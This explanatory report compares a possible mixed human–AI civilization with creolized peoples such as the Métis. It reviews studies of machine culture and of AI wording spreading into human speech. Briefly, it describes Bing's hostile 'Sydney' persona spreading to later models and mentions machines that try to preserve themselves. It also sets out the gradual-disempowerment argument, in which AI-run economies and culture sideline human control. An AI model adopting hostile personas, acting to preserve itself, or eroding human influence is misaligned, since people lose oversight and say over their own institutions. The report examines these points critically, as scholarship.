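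The questionnaire also covers one group at a time, which suits the French or the Italians better than a people formed by mixture. A fuller version would include separate questions for Métis people about the Métis of 1816, the Cree and the French of the fur trade. Someone could agree strongly on all three without contradiction, because a person can feel that another people's past leads to their own without the two being the same people.

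## Human and AI civilization as a case of mixture

The Métis, the Saramaka and the Cabo Verdeans all formed from human groups. Some writers now expect a mixed civilization of humans and artificial intelligence (AI). They mostly have in mind large language models, programs such as ChatGPT that produce text after training on enormous amounts of human writing. Whether such a civilization would continue humanity or replace it depends partly on what "mixed" means, and the word can mean at least three things here.

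### Three meanings of a mixed civilization

Humans and AI systems could stay distinct but share a culture, working together and picking up each other's words and methods. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) calls such arrangements hybrid human–AI societies. This is a merger with surviving parents as long as people also keep a culture of their own. If neither side had any culture apart from the shared one, it would be a complete merger of cultures, even if every human were still alive.

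A mixed civilization could also consist of individuals who are physically part human and part machine, such as people with computers connected to their brains. This case is the closest parallel to the Métis, because each person is mixed. If unaltered humans and separate machines still exist alongside the new group, it is a merger with surviving parents, and if neither exists, it is a complete merger.

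Finally, AI systems alone might carry on a culture that began as human. This would be one culture passing to a new group, not a merger of two. If humans had died out, the AI systems would have replaced them without being their biological descendants, but would still continue their languages and perhaps some of their institutions.

| Who carries the culture | Kind of case |
|---|---|
| Humans and AI systems, as separate members | Merger with surviving parents, if a human culture also goes on apart from the shared one |
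| Individuals who are part human and part machine | The same, if unaltered humans and separate machines remain |
| AI systems alone | Not a merger |

The first two meanings are easy to confuse. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) discusses both "hybrots", which couple living tissue to electronics, and the "humanbot", a human and an AI system that are tightly linked but remain separate agents. Solé, Seoane and colleagues argue that being a hybrid no longer depends only on physical attachment. That may be true of thinking, since two linked agents can solve a problem that neither could solve alone. But someone who consults a chatbot all day still has a wholly human body and can have wholly human children.

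Other writers combine all three meanings. In *Artificial Superintelligence, Sentience, and Singularity*, Al-Rodhan (2026) describes a "hybrid civilisational horizon" that includes superhuman AI, humanoid robots and synthetic biology, and asks when a tool becomes a rival or successor. It matters which of these futures a writer is defending, because a person could welcome AI colleagues and still dread a world with no humans in it.

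### Writers who make the comparison

Few scholars have compared the mixing of humans and AI with creolization. The main exception is the literary scholar Louis Chude-Sokei, whose book *The Sound of Culture* has a chapter on creolization and artificial intelligence, according to the contents list in Futuristically Ancient's *Moving on the Wires* (2015). In HKW's *Rasse und Technologie eine kreolische Geschichte*, he describes creolization as happening between humans and technology as much as between races or cultural groups. His evidence comes from slavery, in which slaveholders used people as tools and placed them somewhere between human, animal and machine. The technology also changed, as when African farming traditions altered the plantation and Black music expanded what recording technology could do.

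Chude-Sokei also tried the idea out in music. He and the electronic group Mouse on Mars made an album with a speech algorithm based on his own voice, which he describes in CTM Festival's *Creolisation and Machine Synthesis*. They trained it on the flaws and variations of speech instead of the standard form. He took from Brathwaite the idea that a new dialect leads to new music, and that new music signals a new people. He wondered whether inventing a dialect would invent a being who was fluent in it, or whether this was reading science fiction too literally. The Gurindji give some reason to think this reading was too literal, because they made a whole new language without becoming a new people.

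Chude-Sokei's argument about law is more substantial. Glass Bead's *Machines and the Ethics of Miscegenation* quotes the AI expert David Levy, who compared the arrival of robots to mass immigration from an unknown land and cited interracial marriage as a precedent for marrying robots. Chude-Sokei thinks legal personhood is the deeper precedent. The United States adopted the Fourteenth Amendment in 1868 to secure the rights of former slaves, but by the 1880s a railway company was using it to claim the rights of a "person". He concludes that the law can widen the category of person, and that machines will gain recognition more through their relationships with humans than by looking human.

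This history shows how a society might come to recognize AI systems, but it does not establish what those systems are. Enslaved people were persons even when the law wrongly denied it, and a court can declare a company or a program a person without making it able to feel.

Others prefer the image of symbiosis, in which different organisms live in close association. *Writing in Symbiosis* (2025) applies this image to authors who work with language models, and proposes that they adapt in several ways instead of all drifting towards one AI style. Symbiosis fits the first meaning of a mixed civilization better than creolization does, because the partners stay separate. But biologists also count parasitism as symbiosis, so the term leaves open whether the association is good for humans.

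In *An anthropological understanding*, the anthropologists Wells and Vanderveen doubt that there are two parties to mix. They hold that AI is a tool that adds to what people can do, not a separate form of intelligence. If they are right, a "mixed" civilization is a human one with new tools.

### Research on machine culture

Most of the evidence comes from researchers who study how culture changes as people create, copy and choose among ideas. *Machine Culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) brought AI into this field. *Social Physics* (2026) defines machine culture as cultural traits that machines generate or pass on, along with the ways machines change how traits vary, spread and survive. For example, image generators produce new designs, and recommendation systems influence which ones people see. People's choices also shape the models, because companies train them on human judgments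 of which answers are better. Han and colleagues suggest studying this training as cultural selection acting on AI.

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people would keep a machine's discovery after the machine was gone. Players earned points by choosing ten moves through a network of links, each worth between −50 and +400 points. The best strategy was to accept losses early to reach the most valuable links later. People tend to avoid losses, and only one of the 600 participants in all-human populations discovered this strategy.

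The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three of the first eight players were machines that had practised on 1,000 networks. All later players were human. Each newcomer saw the scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing which were machines.

In the first generation that could learn from others, 90 per cent of players chose to learn from a machine. The strategy lasted to the end in nine of the fifteen mixed populations. By the last generation, every player in the mixed populations could trace a line of teachers back to a machine. About 30 to 50 per cent of the human players in each generation described the strategy in their own words, so many of them understood what they were copying.

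The task favored this outcome because people could hardly find the strategy alone but could learn it by watching, and the scores made its value obvious. In the researchers' simulations, machines had much less influence when these conditions were missing. The history of the board game Go also suggests caution. After the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, professionals began to leave familiar openings earlier. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) reports that this disruption was modest and brief compared with four centuries of recorded games.

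Youngblood and colleagues argue that AI's effect on a culture depends on who takes part, in what proportions and how they are connected. Some of the studies they review show people's work becoming more alike. When people working without AI invented a toy from a brick and a fan, no two ideas were the same. Among people who used ChatGPT, 94 per cent of ideas overlapped with others, and nine people independently chose the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

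Other studies have found that mixture adds variety. In one, networks of humans, AI agents or both rewrote stories over many rounds. The AI-only networks began with the most varied stories, but the mixed networks later overtook them. The AI agents kept little of the stories they received, while the humans preserved characters and plots. This is some evidence that AI systems on their own would do a poor job of carrying on a human culture, although newer models may well keep more of what they receive.

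### AI wording in human writing and speech

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and text written with its help soon became common. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimates that by late 2024 AI had helped write about 18 per cent of the text of financial complaints in the United States, up to 24 per cent of corporate press releases and nearly 14 per cent of United Nations press releases. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) cites an estimate that 57 per cent of medical research articles in 2025 showed signs of AI help.

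These figures do not show that people's own language has changed, since an author may paste in what a model wrote. Speech is better evidence. Hiromu Yakura of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin began studying it after noticing that he was saying "delve" more often, according to Scientific American. In their first analysis, reported in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues transcribed about 280,000 academic talks on YouTube and compared each word's trend before and after ChatGPT's release. In the 18 months after the release, "delve" rose by about 48 per cent and "adept" by 51 per cent beyond their earlier trends. The researchers found no comparable rise when they moved the supposed turning point one or two years earlier.

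Yakura and colleagues later extended the study to 740,249 hours of speech, from 360,445 academic talks and 771,591 podcast episodes, and again found an abrupt rise in words that ChatGPT uses unusually often. As *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) explains, they used a synthetic control to attribute the rise to ChatGPT. This method estimates how a word's frequency would have changed without ChatGPT by combining comparison series that followed a similar trend before the release.

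Some of these speakers may have been reading scripts that ChatGPT had helped to write. To avoid this problem, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, collected 22.1 million words from 17 conversational podcasts on science and technology. Of the 20 words they tracked that language models overuse, 14 became more common after 2022. The weighted average rise was about 23 per cent, against 3 per cent for synonyms. But "realm", which had risen in the academic talks, fell in the podcasts. Lex Fridman's show also supplied about 21 per cent of the words before 2022 and 31 per cent afterwards, so part of the change may reflect who was talking.

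The strongest causal evidence comes from a randomized experiment in a 2026 version of Yakura's study. In *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic*, the linguist Kunmei Han (2026) reports that people who encountered a word in conversation with an AI partner used it more often after the conversation ended.

The pattern extends beyond English. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave a model the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences in each language and compared its endings with the journalists'. He then measured how often the 20 words the model most overused in each language appeared in real news reports. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, their frequency rose in 26 of the 34 languages, and by an average of 15.1 per cent across all 34, while that of comparison words fell by 4.5 per cent. Verbs meaning "emphasize" were among the overused words in 24 languages,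 including languages unrelated to each other. Since journalists also use AI to write, these results show that the wording is spreading through the news, but not that journalists have absorbed it.

The changes in speech are real but small. In the podcasts, "delve" rose from about three uses per million words to about four. Kriolu, by comparison, took most of its words from Portuguese. If creolization means major restructuring, as Stewart proposed, AI has not creolized English. Speakers use certain words more often, but the grammar in these studies is still English.

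### One parent or two

None of this research tests the comparison against the history of actual mixed peoples. The test that follows is this report's own inference from that history.

The Portuguese and the Wolof had separate histories before they met, but language models are trained on human writing. In this respect AI is less like a second parent group than like the Crow, who separated from the Hidatsa. AI is now mixing back into human civilization, like a channel in the braided river that rejoins the stream it left.

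Kunmei Han reaches a similar view through creole studies. She extends Mufwene's account, in which speakers build their own language by selecting from the forms they hear. She argues that a language model is a "distributional mediator" rather than just another speaker. It gathers language from a whole population, changes how common each form is, and sends the result back to people, who still choose what to say.

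The formula for a gene's frequency in a mixed population also gives the size of this effect. If a share *a* of the sentences a person reads comes from AI, a word's overall frequency is *aq* + (1 − *a*)*p*, where *q* is its frequency in AI text and *p* its frequency in human text. In Juzek's English sample, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of 100,000 AI endings but only 16 of 100,000 human ones. Someone who got one sentence in ten from AI would meet the word about 532 times in 100,000 sentences, 33 times as often as in human text alone. Since "emphasize" was already an ordinary English word, this is a difference of quantity, which Moore warned against treating as a difference of kind.

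However, AI does more than repackage what people have written. The machines in the network experiment found their strategy by trial and error, and AlphaGo improved by playing against itself. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) calls AI a "partly alien" addition to social life. Where AI contributes something that nobody had recorded or thought of, it is more like an independent parent.

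### Children and founders

Human peoples mix mainly through children who grow up with both groups, as many Métis children did. Humans and AI systems have no children together, so the nearest counterparts are human children who grow up talking to AI and new models trained on text written by people who use AI.

We can learn little about such children from the speech studies, because academic lecturers and podcast guests are mostly adults. Adults readily pick up new words, but at Lajamanu young speakers built a new system of tenses. If AI ever restructures a human language, the first signs may therefore appear among children who talk with it from an early age. Chude-Sokei expects people who encounter machines as children to become especially attached to them, though a child's attachment to a chatbot may not be mutual.

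A trait has already passed from one AI system to others through human culture, without a human child being involved. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile and occasionally hostile character called Sydney. Users shared the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and this text entered the training data of later models. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) report in *Gradual Disempowerment* that models from other companies fall into the same behaviour after a few lines of prompting.

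In the network experiment, three early machines shaped everything that followed because they scored higher. The five human founders in each mixed population were there just as early, but none of their lines of teachers lasted. The result is therefore not clear support for something like the founder principle, since we cannot tell from it whether an early but mediocre AI system would have had a lasting influence.

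Developers can also change a model directly, which nobody could do to a colony's first speakers. ChatGPT's strong preference for "delve" faded in later versions, and human use of the word has since fallen in several kinds of podcast. The first AI systems may therefore have less lasting influence on vocabulary than a colony's founders did. Early decisions may matter more when they are hard to reverse, as with laws about what AI systems may own or decide.

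### Whose words prevail

Mufwene explains the different outcomes of mixture partly by the groups' relative size and power. In Haiti and Cabo Verde, the people in power supplied most of the words in the creole languages.

A few companies make the AI models that millions of people talk to, so those companies hold much of the power. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* traces the words that AI models overuse mainly to the stage of training in which people judge a model's answers. The words that spread may therefore reflect those judges' tastes and the companies' decisions about training. This makes the spread of AI wording look more like a government teaching a standard language in its schools than like contact between two peoples.

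The comparison with slavery is even less exact. Like slaves, AI systems are property and work without pay, but their words spread as the masters' did. The comparison has moral force only if AI systems have interests that their owners could violate. Palmié's objection to borrowing the word "creolization" also applies here, since most people who use a chatbot have suffered nothing like Caribbean slavery.

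People can also resist AI's influence on their language. Once "delve" became known as an AI word, writers had a reason to avoid it, much as neighbouring groups sometimes exaggerate differences in speech. But Kunmei Han points out that the models began using the word less at about the same time, so its decline cannot be attributed only to writers avoiding it.

### Interests and experiences

The Métis and the Saramaka formed from groups of people who could suffer and hope, but nobody knows whether AI systems can do either. Guilbeault and colleagues describe an active debate over whether the statistical methods behind current AI could ever produce perceptions and feelings like ours. Some researchers argue that a system trained only on text cannot connect its words to the world they describe.

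If AI systems experience nothing, only humans have anything at stake in a mixed civilization, and AI would be closer to a medium such as writing than to a member of the culture. If AI systems do have experiences, humans could wrong them, and a fair civilization would have to take their interests into account.

Al-Rodhan thinks moral recognition will become unavoidable. He would base dignity on intelligence and agency, not biology alone, and mentions machines that show a continuous identity, pursue goals or try to preserve themselves. There is a good case against requiring biology, because a being that could suffer would matter whatever it was made of. But these behaviours are weak evidence of experience in a language model. Human writing is full of people who defend themselves and fear death, so a model could imitate them without feeling anything.

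Uncertainty about whether AI systems feel anything matters most for a civilization made up only of them. Such a civilization would resemble the earlier case of an enemy who kills a whole people after their books and songs have spread elsewhere. If the AI systems felt nothing, human songs would survive with nobody to enjoy them. If the systems had good lives, that would be worth a great deal, but it wouldn't undo what had happened to the humans.

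### Continuation and gradual disempowerment

A civilization that humans share with AI could continue humanity in most respects. Its human members would descend from earlier humans, live on the same land and speak languages that grew out of the old ones. Courts and churches could continue with AI staff. By these measures, it would continue humanity more fully than Cabo Verde continues either the Portuguese or the Wolof. If people also make what they learn from machines their own, as many did in the network experiment, AI might be one more source of human culture, as Portuguese was for Kriolu.

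Kulveit and colleagues argue that such continuity could hide a serious loss. In their view, economies, states and cultures have served humans fairly well partly because they could not run without human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Ideas last only if people believe them and pass them on, so a culture that badly harmed its community tended to disappear along with it.

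AI could weaken this dependence without a sudden takeover. Suppose AI systems come to write most stories, recommend them to readers and eventually make up much of the audience. The stories that spread would then be the ones that suit AI systems, whether or not they are good for people. Losses in one area could also worsen losses in others. For example, companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and people without economic power would find it harder to object.

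The researchers describe two outcomes. In the milder one, human culture flourishes but becomes marginal. They compare this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have new tools and wider audiences but little influence over the states they live in. In the more extreme one, culture operates mainly "for and between AI systems", and people can neither understand it nor benefit from it.

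None of the seven respects of continuation is a reliable test for this. A culture could keep its languages, institutions and name, and its members could still consider themselves the same people, while it served them less and less. Slave societies had already shown that a culture can continue without being good for the people who live in it, since a plantation colony could keep its laws and its church for generations while working people to death.

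That example also counts against part of the argument, because if cultures could do such harm for so long while depending on human labour, dependence was never a strong protection. Kulveit and colleagues accept that it was imperfect, but they may overstate how much of people's welfare it explains. Their forecast also assumes that people will let AI take over most roles in the economy and culture. People might instead reserve some roles for humans by law, or share out the wealth that AI produces. The researchers propose ways to slow the process but say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop it.

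Mixed and colonized peoples have sometimes won back land and recognition, but often because somebody needed them. Fur companies needed the pemmican that Métis hunters supplied, and the Gurindji land campaign began as a strike by workers the cattle stations depended on. If AI could do the same work, a strike would put far less pressure on an employer. People would have to rely more on votes, the law or the goodwill of whoever controlled the AI.

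More evidence could settle only part of this disagreement. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyse arguments about AI from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. Guests who disagreed about whether AI might cause human extinction mostly differed over forecasts and causes. Disagreements about AI and human relationships were more often over values and definitions, such as what counts as genuine connection. The dispute over a mixed civilization involves both kinds of disagreement. People can make different forecasts about whether humans will keep enough power to steer it, and events could prove some of those forecasts wrong. But two people who agreed that humans would end up comfortable and powerless could still disagree about whether the civilization belonged to humans.
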